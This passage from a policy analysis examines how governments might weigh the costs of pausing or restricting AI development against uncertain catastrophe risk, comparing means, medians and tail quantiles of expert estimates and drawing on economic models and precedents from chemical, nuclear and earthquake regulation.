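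When one lab slows down, rivals who keep going can cancel much of the benefit. In the row where one lab slows down alone, it almost stops its capability research, but the other two only cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. If the prize for leading were smaller relative to what each lab would keep anyway, a modest slowdown by one lab could even lead the others to speed up. Labs also adjust to rules that do not limit speed. When Gan requires every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they race harder, and the risk falls only to about 54%.

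The model of two racing states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* gives a similar result. A joint pause removes all of an assumed 15% risk. But if only one of two equally capable states pauses, its rival's chance of winning can rise from 50% to about 82%. The rival still takes the same risks, so the overall risk falls only to 12.3%, which makes r about 18%.

### Tolerable risk in economic models

Economists have mostly asked how much risk society should accept to have advanced AI at all. This is a special case of the break-even formula. Never building the technology removes all of its risk, so r is 1, and C is everything AI would have added to human welfare. The break-even risk is then C/L.

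In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who must choose between two futures. In one, AI never takes over decision-making, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk. In the other, AI takes over and the economy grows by 30% a year, but there is a chance that everyone dies immediately. The planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year.

The answer depends mostly on risk aversion. The model represents this with a parameter, θ (theta), which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and even great wealth adds little for someone who is already comfortable. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1 because most empirical estimates support that, and use 1.5 as their baseline.

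| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest tolerable extinction risk, as published | The same, if people consume 50 times the survival minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The last column is recalculated with one input changed. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive, and their published thresholds fit a present-day value of about 47,000. At that value, someone who spends $47,000 a year would need only $1 a year to stay alive. People are then so close to the ceiling on welfare that faster growth would barely benefit them. If they consume 50 times the minimum instead, the baseline threshold rises from 0.28% to 8.8%. The published 0.28% is therefore weak support for a ban on advanced AI. The sharp fall in tolerance as θ rises does not depend on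 this input.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the tolerable risk. Growiec and Prettner show that counting larger future populations has the same effect as lowering the discount rate. When θ is 1, cutting the rate from 3% to 1% raises the tolerable risk from 45% to 69%, because the benefits of rapid growth keep accumulating. When θ is 1.5, cutting it from 3% to 0.2% lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Welfare then has a ceiling, so a slowly growing economy eventually gets close to the same level as a fast one. AI only gets it there sooner, while extinction is permanent.

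Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, examined the same trade-off between growth and extinction in a 2024 paper. Growiec and Prettner note that he also considers AI that cures diseases and lowers mortality, which makes accepting the risk more attractive. Longer lives do not lose their value as extra consumption does, so a planner with a high θ might accept some risk of extinction for them. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online summary of Jones's paper, extends his model to allow for growth without advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because the alternative to AI is no longer stagnation and giving up AI means losing less.

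*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. Growiec and Prettner worry that the decision for everyone may be made by a few political leaders or company heads, whose careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks.

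In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones moves from whether society should accept the danger to how much it should spend to reduce it. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, if the spending worked. Most versions of his full model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations.

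These values imply a low break-even risk for a moderately expensive restriction. Suppose a restriction costs 1% of GDP a year for five years and removes a fifth of the risk. If removing one percentage point of risk is worth a year's GDP, the break-even risk is 0.25%. But Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At that rate, removing one percentage point is worth about 13% of a year's GDP, and the break-even risk rises to 1.9%. Both figures leave out the deaths that AI might have prevented during the delay.

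Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for future people. They object that giving full weight to all future generations would require people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and they think democratic governments cannot base policy on that.

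For competing governments, the threshold also depends on what their rivals do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* gives a state a score of 1 for a safe win, a negative score for a catastrophe and, if the winner takes everything, 0 for a safe loss. With two equally capable states and the assumed 15% risk from racing, the model's formulas give two thresholds. If the rival pauses, a state should also pause if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, the state should pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these values, each state does best by copying the other, so either a joint pause or a race can be stable, and which one occurs depends on trust.

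When losing safely still brings 30% of the winner's benefit, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the thresholds would be 2.9 and 5.2, so a state would need less reason to pause against a racing rival. This happens because the model assumes that moving faster means taking more risk, so a rival that takes less risk is also slower, and a state gives up less by pausing against it.

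### Pausing at a 5% risk

*AI pause can be the best course of action*, a 2024 forum post, argues that people spend too much time debating how high the risk is. Its author puts the risk at 70%, but says that even if it were 5%, a five-year pause that reduced it to 4% would clearly be good, despite the preventable deaths during those years. Some critics, by contrast, regard a pause as an extreme measure that only near-certain ruin could justify.

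This example has the same r as the five-expert case, one fifth, so the claim is correct if the loss from five years of delay is less than one hundredth of the loss in a catastrophe. That is plausible if the catastrophic loss includes all future generations. Bostrom once calculated that, if everyone who might ever live counts, a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would justify a delay of over 10 million years. In his 2026 paper he reaches a very different conclusion because he counts only people now alive. In a forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom objects strongly to this case for moving quickly. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so concern for people now alive doesn't lead everyone to Bostrom's conclusion.

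The calculation changes if the pause might never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of this, citing the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that people pass on to their children, which governments may never lift. In the five-expert case, suppose that losing advanced AI forever would cost 500 units, and that a pause has a 4% chance of becoming permanent. This raises the expected cost from 10 units to 30, which alone would move the break-even risk from 5% to 15%. However, a permanent ban that worked would also remove all the risk from AI. Including that benefit raises r from 20% to about 23% and lowers the break-even risk to 13%.

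The comparison with cloning probably overstates how long a ban on advanced AI would last. Few companies or armies lose much by not cloning people, but many would want to resume AI development, and some might do so secretly. *AI pause can be the best course of action* accepts that a pause could be hard to end, but says that critics should judge the best version that supporters could realistically obtain. A fixed end date would be one safeguard, although a government could extend it. The chance that a pause becomes permanent is a good reason to design it carefully, but it rules out a pause at a 5% risk level only if permanence is fairly likely or would be very harmful.

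People also disagree about timing. One reader of the post would not support a campaign for a pause yet, even at a 5% risk. If campaigners warn of disaster before each new model and nothing terrible happens, people may ignore them when a dangerous model finally appears. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues for pausing as soon as possible, because stopping takes time and a first pause would make later ones much more likely.

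These effects on later decisions can matter more than the early pause's direct effect. Suppose an early pause costs 10 units and removes only 2% of the risk, so it breaks even when the risk is 50%. If it also raises the chance of a later pause by 10 percentage points, and that pause would cost another 10 units and remove half of the remaining risk, the break-even risk falls to about 16%. If the early pause instead lowers the chance of the later one by the same amount, it increases the total risk.

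## Deciding on the mean

A government needs a single probability to compare with a break-even risk, but the five-expert case gives it five. Under standard decision theory, the right probability to use for a single yes-or-no event is the mean of the uncertainty distribution, regardless of the spread around it.

### Why only the mean counts for one event

Five urns of 1,000 balls each can represent the five experts' estimates. They contain 1, 5, 20, 100 and 400 red balls, and drawing a red ball stands for a catastrophe. If someone picks an urn at random and draws one ball, each of the 5,000 balls is equally likely to come out. Of these, 526 are red, so the chance of drawing red is 10.52%. The chance would be the same if all the balls were in one large urn.

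The general proof is short. Suppose the decision-maker gives weight w₁ to a theory on which the catastrophe probability is p₁, weight w₂ to a theory on which it is p₂, and so on. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and an action has utility U if the catastrophe happens and V if it does not. Under the first theory, the action's expected utility is p₁U + (1 − p₁)V. Averaging over all the theories gives

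mU + (1 − m)V, where m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here m is the mean of the uncertainty distribution, and the separate estimates affect the decision only through m. A restriction that cuts every estimate by a fifth also cuts the mean by a fifth. A government should therefore make the same choice under any two distributions with the same mean. If it weights the five experts equally, it should act as if it knew the risk to be exactly 10.52%.

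Risk aversion does not change this. A cautious government can set U as low as it likes, but there are still only two outcomes, and the experts disagree only about their probabilities. Expected-utility theory has no separate penalty for not knowing a probability. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, argues that it doesn't need one, though ambiguity-averse people would want a different rule.

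*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) reached the same result by asking what it could mean to be uncertain about a probability. Howard's answer is that you are uncertain about a "definitive" number, which you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. Consistency then requires your probability for a single event to be the mean of that number's distribution. Howard explicitly rejects the median, which others had suggested. The mean is also the number to use in any decision that someone has to make without further information.

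Betting shows the problem with using the median or the 95th percentile instead of the mean. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets that pay 1,000 units if the ball is red, and picks a new urn at random for each ticket. At 20 units, the price based on the median, the bookmaker would lose about 85 units a ticket on average. At 400 units, the price based on the 95th percentile, customers would lose almost 300 units a ticket on average. Both sides would break even on average only at 105.2 units, the price based on the mean.

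At the mean estimate, the restriction in the five-expert case saves about 21 units, enough to justify a cost of 10 but not 30. This assumes that the restriction removes a fifth of the risk whichever expert is right. If the theory behind the 40% estimate implied that extra time for research achieves nothing, the saving would fall to about 5 units. If the restriction instead halved the risk under that theory, the saving would rise to 45 units, enough to justify even a cost of 30. When the effect of a restriction depends on which theory is right, the government should average the reduction in risk under each theory, which it can't work out from the mean risk alone.

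### The mean is not a middle view

Four of the five experts give estimates below the mean, because the 40% estimate accounts for most of it. The mean is therefore less of a compromise between extremes than people sometimes think. With the other estimates unchanged, the restriction is worthwhile at a cost of 10 units if the most worried expert's estimate is above 12.4%, and at a cost of 30 units if it is above 62.4%.

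The 40% estimate has a large influence on the mean, but a government that finds it poorly argued can give it less weight. The median would not reflect the estimate's size even if the argument for it were excellent. Suppose the 40% estimate gets a weight of 5% and the other four share the rest equally. The mean is then about 5%, and the restriction roughly breaks even at a cost of 10 units. Someone who accepts the other numbers in the case but still opposes the restriction must therefore think the most worried expert has less than about a one in twenty chance of being right.

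### The regulatory case for means

Much of the practical argument for using means comes from the regulation of cancer-causing chemicals. In the 1980s, US agencies made cautious assumptions at each step of a risk estimate, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aimed for a "plausible upper bound". Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) argued that this practice might even increase the total risk to the public.

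They illustrate the problem with a choice between two chemicals. A year's exposure to chemical A carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. B is ten times as dangerous as A if judged by its upper bound, but its mean risk is 1 in 20,000, half of A's. Anyone who has to accept one of the two is safer with B, however risk-averse they are.

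Cautious assumptions also compound. If an estimate is the product of five independent factors, and the analyst sets each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. The exaggeration varies between hazards, which is one reason ranking them by upper bounds can put them in the wrong order.

A dispute over leaded petrol shows how this can happen. When the EPA decided to tighten its limit on lead in 1985, critics objected that petrol would contain more benzene, a carcinogen. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers whose exposure was more than 1,000 times the public's. For lead and heart disease, it counted only white men aged 40 to 59, because the data on them were best. Comparing the two estimates directly would therefore have overstated the importance of benzene. The rule survived, partly because even the cautious estimate for benzene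 from service stations was under four cancers a year, while reducing lead might prevent 5,000 deaths.

An AI pause raises the same problem if it delays medical advances. If a government uses the 95th percentile for the risk of catastrophe but a best estimate for the deaths caused by delay, it exaggerates only one side of the comparison. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, find a related imbalance at the US Food and Drug Administration. They say the agency worries too much about approving harmful drugs and too little about withholding useful ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

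Using the mean can raise or lower an estimate, depending on the figure it replaces. Nichols and Zeckhauser consider a chemical with a 90% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 10,000. The mean risk is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the upper figure but almost twice the most likely one. Chemical regulators started from upper bounds, so using means would have lowered their estimates. Reports on AI risk often give medians, and switching to means usually raises those estimates.

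According to the National Academies' *Approaches to Accounting for Uncertainty*, an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's 2013 report, decisions based on the tail of a distribution instead of its mean typically misallocate scarce resources, and the waste can make people cynical about regulation. The National Academies are less certain how often cautious assumptions compound in practice, and cite research that found both dramatic and milder cases.

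A regulator who uses means can still give special weight to terrible outcomes. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend doing this by placing a higher value on preventing them. If people dread cancer more than car accidents, a government can count a cancer death as worse without pretending that cancer is more likely. Similarly, anyone who thinks 1,000 units is too low for human extinction should raise the loss, not the probability.

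An early proposal for nuclear safety goals took this approach, increasing the loss assigned to large accidents without changing their estimated frequency. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the proposal, which the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety made in 1980. The committee wanted one accident with many early deaths to count for more than the same number of deaths in small accidents, and proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. Used as an exponent on the number of deaths, this makes 1,000 early deaths in one accident count as about 4,000. In its final policy of 1986, the Commission adopted mean estimates for comparing reactors with its goals for the risk of death, but still expected analysts to examine the uncertainty around them.

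Reactor analysts can calculate a mean partly from records of failed pumps and valves. The mean of five opinions about AI is based on much less evidence, but so are the median and the 95th percentile of the same opinions. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge that scientists often have no objective way to judge between rival models of cancer, and suggest asking several experts for subjective probabilities. Analysts of AI risk are normally in the same position and already rely on expert opinion.

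Even with good data, a mean is only as accurate as the distribution it comes from. When the US Army Corps of Engineers was designing and building New Orleans's levees in the 1970s and 1980s, it estimated that a Category 4 hurricane would occur once in 100 years. Two hurricanes of Category 3 or above had struck the region in the previous 20 years. If storms were more frequent than the Corps believed, its estimates of both the average damage and any high quantile would have been too low. The National Academies note that the levees also became less protective over time, which no analysis of past storms would have revealed.

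### Several events with the same unknown risk

The result for a single event does not extend to several events that share an unknown risk. Suppose a million people will use whichever of the two chemicals the government allows. Chemical A would cause about 100 cancers a year, while B has a 95% chance of causing none and a 5% chance of about 1,000. (Nichols and Zeckhauser give numbers a tenth as large, which do not match the risks they start from.) B still halves the expected number of cancers. But a society that considered 1,000 cancers more than 20 times as bad as 100 could consistently choose A. Nichols and Zeckhauser are extremely sceptical of such preferences. The issue does not arise for human extinction, because it happens to everyone or to no one.

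Repetition over time could matter for AI, however. Suppose developers release three generations of models, each with the same unknown risk of catastrophe, and the outcomes are independent given that risk. Using the mean for each release gives 1 − (1 − 0.1052)³, or 28.4%, as the chance of at least one catastrophe. The correct answer is 22.6%, which we get by calculating the three-release risk from each of the five experts' estimates and averaging the results. Those results range from 0.3% to 78.4%.

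The answers differ because a safe release is evidence about which expert is right. It counts most heavily against the 40% estimate, so the risk of the next release falls.

| | Five-expert case | Risk known to be 10.52% |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Second release, if the first was safe | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| Third release, if the first two were safe | 6.1% | 10.5% |
| At least one catastrophe in three releases | 22.6% | 28.4% |

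Evidence can also raise the estimated risk. If the catastrophe were survivable, one occurrence would raise the probability of another at the next release from 10.5% to 32.4%. The chance of three disasters in three releases would be 1.3%, about eleven times the cube of the mean. In Howard's example, a failure at one nuclear plant in a supposedly safe group can considerably raise the probability of a failure at a second. He shows that, in general, the probability of a given number of events in three trials depends on the averages of p, p² and p³, so the best choice may differ between two distributions with the same mean.

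Averaging the risk of one release before calculating the risk of three can change a decision about AI. Suppose a restriction cuts the risk of each of the three releases by a fifth and costs 40 units in total. Using the mean risk of one release gives a saving of about 52 units, which would justify the restriction, but the correct saving is about 33 units, less than the restriction costs. This does not favour the median or a tail quantile, because the correct figure of 22.6% is itself the mean of the five possible three-round risks.

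The decline from 10.5% to 6.1% depends on each generation being equally dangerous. If more capable models are riskier, two safe releases may be weak evidence that the third is safe, and a government that relied on them would be too confident.

The spread also matters when a government can learn more before deciding. If research might reveal which expert is closest to the truth, the government could wait and restrict AI only if the risk proved high enough. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) challenges official guidance that tells analysts to quantify their uncertainty about probabilities, but only for cases where someone must make a final decision using present information. In those cases, knowing the spread often has no value once the analyst has the mean. When the decision can wait, the spread helps to show how much research is worth, though Howard points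 out that knowing the true probability can never be worth more than knowing whether the event will happen.

### Losses without a limit

A probability can't exceed 1, so the mean of the five experts' estimates will always be finite, but an expected loss can be infinite. Suppose there is a one in two chance of losing 1 unit, a one in four chance of losing 2 and a one in eight chance of losing 4, with the loss doubling and the probability halving indefinitely. Each possibility adds half a unit to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. Any restriction that removed even a tiny share of such a risk would be worthwhile, whatever finite loss it caused.

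The economist Martin Weitzman derived a result of this kind for climate change in 2009 and called it the dismal theorem. Like Growiec and Prettner's model, it assumes that people value extra consumption more when they are poorer. When θ is 1.5, halving consumption makes an extra unit about 2.8 times as valuable. The average value of an extra unit stays finite only if the probability of ever lower consumption falls fast enough to offset this increase.

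Weitzman showed that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption can be infinite. Researchers have to estimate from limited data how variable the future could be, and their uncertainty about that variability gives the distribution of outcomes a heavy tail, meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Taken literally, an infinite expected value means society should give up almost everything it has now to be slightly better off in the worst futures.

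The usual reply is that no outcome is infinitely bad. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), the economist Robert Pindyck argues that letting the value of extra consumption grow without limit makes little sense. With a limit, the infinite result disappears, and a heavy-tailed distribution can justify less spending than a thin-tailed one. People also accept small risks of death in exchange for money or convenience, so they do not treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. Weitzman recognised that a limit would make the answer finite, but stressed that it would then depend heavily on a number nobody knows.

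The five-expert case has the same weakness. If the restriction causes a loss of 10 units, the break-even risk is 5% for a catastrophic loss of 1,000 units, 0.5% for 10,000 and 0.05% for 100,000. The last figure is below every expert's estimate, so the restriction would be worthwhile whichever statistic the government used. If a catastrophe were instead an infinite loss, and a pause also had some chance of causing one, perhaps by depriving humanity of a technology it needed to survive, both options would have infinite expected losses and the government could not compare them.

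Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a simple model to suggest how AI losses might have a heavy tail. A system is safe until some quantity, such as computing power, passes a critical threshold. The system then jumps to a new state, and the damage can grow as a power of the distance past the threshold. Under some assumptions, large losses follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has an infinite mean if its tail is heavy enough. But when damage grows as a power of that distance, the mean is infinite only if the quantity itself has a heavy tail, and computing power has physical and financial limits. The model is purely theoretical, so it is not evidence that AI losses behave like this.

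### Catastrophes nobody has described

An expected loss can also be wrong because analysts left events out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. Someone who relies on past experience will miss many in the second group. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing 1,000 units has an expected loss of 10 units a year. If an analyst has only a 30% chance of thinking of that event, their estimate will be 7 units too low on average.

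Carpenter and colleagues propose to find missing events by combining storytelling with insurance. One team writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the loss it would cause. The teams repeat the exercise with new stories while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. One scenario describes a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta and specifies the wind direction. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls on the federal government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

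Vivid stories could also make people overestimate a risk. Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can dismiss a frightening but implausible story. This works only if the underwriters are less anxious than the writers, and nobody has tested that for AI. The exercise might also create false confidence, since people who spend months imagining disasters may think they have missed few.

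Their method doesn't answer Weitzman's argument, because their model assumes that the expected loss is finite. It also gives no reason to prefer tail quantiles to means, since leaving an event out of the analysis can distort both. Adding the missing event may raise the mean without changing the 95th percentile. Such omissions are most serious when analysts add up the risks of listed scenarios. An expert who gives 10% as the overall chance of an AI catastrophe can include an allowance for causes nobody has described, although there is no good way to check whether that allowance is large enough.

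## Deciding on a tail quantile

Many people feel that a government facing a possible catastrophe should act on a cautious estimate of the risk instead of an average one. The simplest way to do this is to pick a tail quantile of the uncertainty distribution, such as the 95th percentile, and restrict AI if that quantile exceeds the break-even risk.

In the five-expert case, a restriction that costs 30 units has a break-even risk of 15%. A government that uses the 80th percentile, which is 10%, would not restrict AI, but one that uses the 95th, which is 40%, would. If the restriction costs 10 units, the break-even risk is 5%, and a government using either percentile would restrict AI.

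A government that uses the 95th percentile restricts AI unless it is at least 95% confident that the risk is no higher than the break-even level. In the example, the government puts 80% of its weight on estimates below 15%, which meets an 80% standard but not a 95% one. How far the remaining estimate lies above 15% does not affect the decision.

People support cautious estimates for different reasons. Some dislike unknown probabilities, some want assurance that a technology is safe, some distrust the people who supply the estimates, and some worry about irreversible losses. These concerns are all reasonable, but most of them call for an adjustment other than a tail quantile.

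### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on a coin with an unknown bias, even if they can choose which side to bet on. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, trace the idea to hypothetical choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 and review the formal models economists have built since.

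Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published one of these models, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The decision-maker lists every probability distribution that fits the evidence, works out the expected result of each option under each distribution, and picks the option whose worst expected result is least bad. In the five-expert case, the worst expected loss is 400 units without the restriction and 350 with it (320 from the remaining risk, plus the cost of 30). A government that followed the model would therefore restrict AI, and would do so as long as the restriction cost less than 80 units.

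This amounts to acting on the highest estimate, which is the same as the 95th percentile here only because the panel is so small. With a larger panel, the two rules would agree if the government discarded the top 5% of its uncertainty distribution and acted on the highest remaining value, but ignoring the highest values would be an odd way to guard against the worst case.

A weighted version mixes the highest and lowest estimates. If the highest gets a weight of α (alpha), the government acts on a risk of α × 40% + (1 − α) × 0.1%. This reaches 15% when α is about 37%, so a government with a higher α would accept a cost of 30 units. At a cost of 10 units, an α of just over 12% is enough. The three middle estimates have no influence, so the result would be the same if they were all 0.2% or all 39%.

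Heal and Millner also describe rules that don't use probabilities. One mixes each option's best and worst outcomes. A government using it would reject the restriction however small its cost, because both catastrophe and safety are possible with or without the restriction, which makes each of them 30 units worse. Another rule, called minmax regret, compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. If the restriction would have prevented a catastrophe, a government that decided against it loses 970 units more than it had to. If the restriction was unnecessary or useless, a government that chose it loses only 30 more than it had to. Minmax regret therefore supports the restriction at any cost below 500 units. Since these two rules give opposite answers, a government can't avoid the dispute over probabilities just by choosing a rule that doesn't use them.

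The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses all five estimates. It gives an option the value

V = v⁻¹(w₁v(U₁) + w₂v(U₂) + …),

where U₁ is the option's expected utility if the first theory is right and w₁ is the weight on that theory. The function v represents the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. If v is a straight line, V is the ordinary mean. If v flattens out as U rises, bad values of U count for more. The inverse function v⁻¹ converts the result back to the original scale.

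*Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2015) applies the model to a nuclear plant that either fails or does not. It uses an exponential v with a single coefficient of ambiguity aversion. When the coefficient is close to zero, a regulator judges the plant by the mean probability that it stays safe. As the coefficient grows, the judgement moves steadily towards the lowest such probability. Two regulators with the same evidence but different coefficients can therefore disagree about whether the plant is acceptable.

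With the same exponential form, a government in the five-expert case would adopt a restriction costing 30 units once it gave a unit of expected loss under the 40% theory about twice the weight of one under the 0.1% theory. At that weighting, it would treat the five estimates as equivalent to a known risk of 12.9%. The restriction would lower this equivalent risk to 9.9%, a reduction worth 30 units. The equivalent risk would fall by more than a fifth because the restriction brings the estimates closer together as well as lowering them.

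None of these models uses a quantile, and people disagree about whether a government should be averse to ambiguity at all. The government in the last example would give up 24 units to replace the five uncertain estimates with a known risk of 10.5%. It would even accept a known risk of 12% in their place, although by its own weights this would make a catastrophe more likely. That seems hard to justify to the people exposed to the risk.

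The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter in a review of guidelines for earthquake studies, makes a similar point with a coin toss. The result is random before the toss, and settled but unknown after the toss until someone looks. A rational person should accept the same bets at both times.

On the other side, Borgonovo and colleagues cite a 1992 paper in which Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck argue that rational people can be willing to pay a premium to replace lack of knowledge with known randomness. Heal and Millner think reasonable people can differ. They say the standard theory makes choices consistent, while ambiguity aversion takes account of how good the evidence is. They also mention an experiment in which the beliefs of some climate scientists did not fit any single set of probabilities.

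An ambiguity-averse government will not always favour restrictions. If the theory behind the 40% estimate implied that extra time for research achieves nothing, the worst expected loss would be 400 units without the restriction and 430 with it. A government using maxmin expected utility would then reject the restriction even at a cost of one unit, although the mean saving would still be about 5. Heal and Millner report that in climate economics, too, ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the best level of emissions cuts. In simulations with a standard climate model, it made cuts more valuable, sometimes dramatically so.

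### Confidence that the risk is below a limit

A regulator may want to be 95% confident that a risk is below some limit. It then has to decide using a quantile, because it has that confidence only if the 95th percentile is no higher than the limit.

Unlike the break-even risk, the limit marks the risk society is prepared to tolerate, and the regulator sets it before looking at the cost of any particular restriction. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure in which a decision-maker first rejects every option that fails a threshold, then chooses among the rest using another criterion, such as expected utility.

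Suppose the limit in the five-expert case is 1%. Only two of the five estimates are that low, so the government can be only 40% confident that the risk is within the limit. The restriction lowers the 95th percentile only from 40% to 32%, which is still far above the limit. A government that insisted on 95% confidence would have to stop development until better evidence arrived, or accept a higher limit.

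This kind of rule works well when refusing permission does fairly little harm and the applicant can address the reason for the refusal. A reactor builder can strengthen the design and apply again. An AI developer can test whether a model helps with a specific task, such as finding software flaws, and some developers already have policies of applying safeguards when they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Nobody can run a comparable test for the overall probability of catastrophe. As long as one expert in five puts that probability at 40% and the government takes that expert seriously, it can't be 95% confident that the probability is below 40%.

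### Estimates from people with an interest

AI developers have a financial interest in low risk estimates. A regulator might use a high percentile to compensate, but the correction would often be the wrong size. If a regulator believes a developer's estimates are half what they should be, it should double them. The 95th percentile of the developer's distribution might be 1.5 or ten times the mean, depending on how uncertain the developer claims to be.

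A developer could also exploit the rule by claiming more certainty than it has. Suppose two companies both give a central estimate of 2%, but one admits that the risk could be as high as 20% and the other insists that it is no more than 3%. A regulator that uses the top of each range would treat the candid company as almost seven times as dangerous. Using the mean reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a wider range usually raises the mean too.

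Two studies of earthquake risk at American nuclear plants, from the late 1980s and early 1990s, show how much the claimed range can matter. The Electric Power Research Institute, funded by the power industry, produced one, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory produced the other. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) reports that the medians for a given site were broadly similar, but Livermore's wider ranges made its means much higher. The industry's narrower ranges need not have been self-serving, because experts can honestly disagree about how much they don't know. But Ake, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns that a study that fails to capture this uncertainty properly may give a biased mean.

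In 1992 the engineer Allin Cornell proposed that when a study's range seems unreliable, the analyst should multiply its median by the ratio of mean to median found in better studies. In the five-expert case that ratio is about 5.3, so a regulator that trusted the panel's spread more than a developer's would convert the developer's median of 2% into a mean of 10.5%. This corrects overconfidence about the range. If the median is also too low, the regulator has to correct that as well or give the source less weight.

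### Losses that nobody can reverse

A catastrophe that people could recover from would be less bad than a permanent one, and the loss of 1,000 units should already reflect this. But irreversible choices also deserve special care because better information may arrive too late to use.

The National Academies discuss this for buildings. If engineers do not expect their estimate of the mean hazard to change during a project's lifetime, they should design for the present mean. If it could change, they have a reason to build in a margin, because strengthening a finished plant is very expensive, while learning that the plant is safer than it needed to be brings only a modest gain. The right margin depends on how much of the uncertainty future research might resolve, not on the total uncertainty.

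Releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is a similar choice, since nobody can recall them once they have been copied. In the five-expert case, the mean risk does not justify a restriction that costs 30 units. Suppose, though, that no restriction is possible after release, but a short delay beforehand would reveal which expert is right. There is a one in five chance that the 40% estimate is correct, in which case the restriction would save 80 units at a cost of 30, a net gain of 50. If any other estimate is correct, the government would allow the release. The delay is therefore worth up to 10 units, one fifth of the 50-unit gain.

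If research could not settle anything in that time, the delay would be worth nothing by this calculation. But the 95th percentile is 40% either way, so the government can't use it to decide whether to wait.

Restrictions can be irreversible too, if a pause turns into a permanent ban. Heal and Millner describe a study of climate policy in which a government could change course in 2085. Under the maxmin rule, the government's best plan was to prepare for the catastrophic scenario at first and relax if the milder one proved right. Such a plan is attractive only if the government can relax later.

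### The dispute over earthquake hazards

Earthquake engineers have argued for decades about whether to use means or quantiles, and the choice affects how nuclear plants are designed. Engineers usually represent their uncertainty with a logic tree. The branches at each fork are alternative models, for example of how often earthquakes happen in a region or how shaking weakens with distance, and analysts give each branch a weight. Each complete path through the tree produces one hazard curve, which shows the yearly chance that shaking at the site exceeds each strength. The whole tree produces a family of curves, like Paté-Cornell's level 5.

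In 2005, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for describing the hazard with percentiles of this family. McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, countered that the mean is "always preferable" to any particular fractile if an engineer needs a single curve to make a decision. They argued that the mean fits modern interpretations of probability and matches how safety goals and cost-benefit analysis already work. Musson (2005), in *Against fractiles*, also supported the mean.

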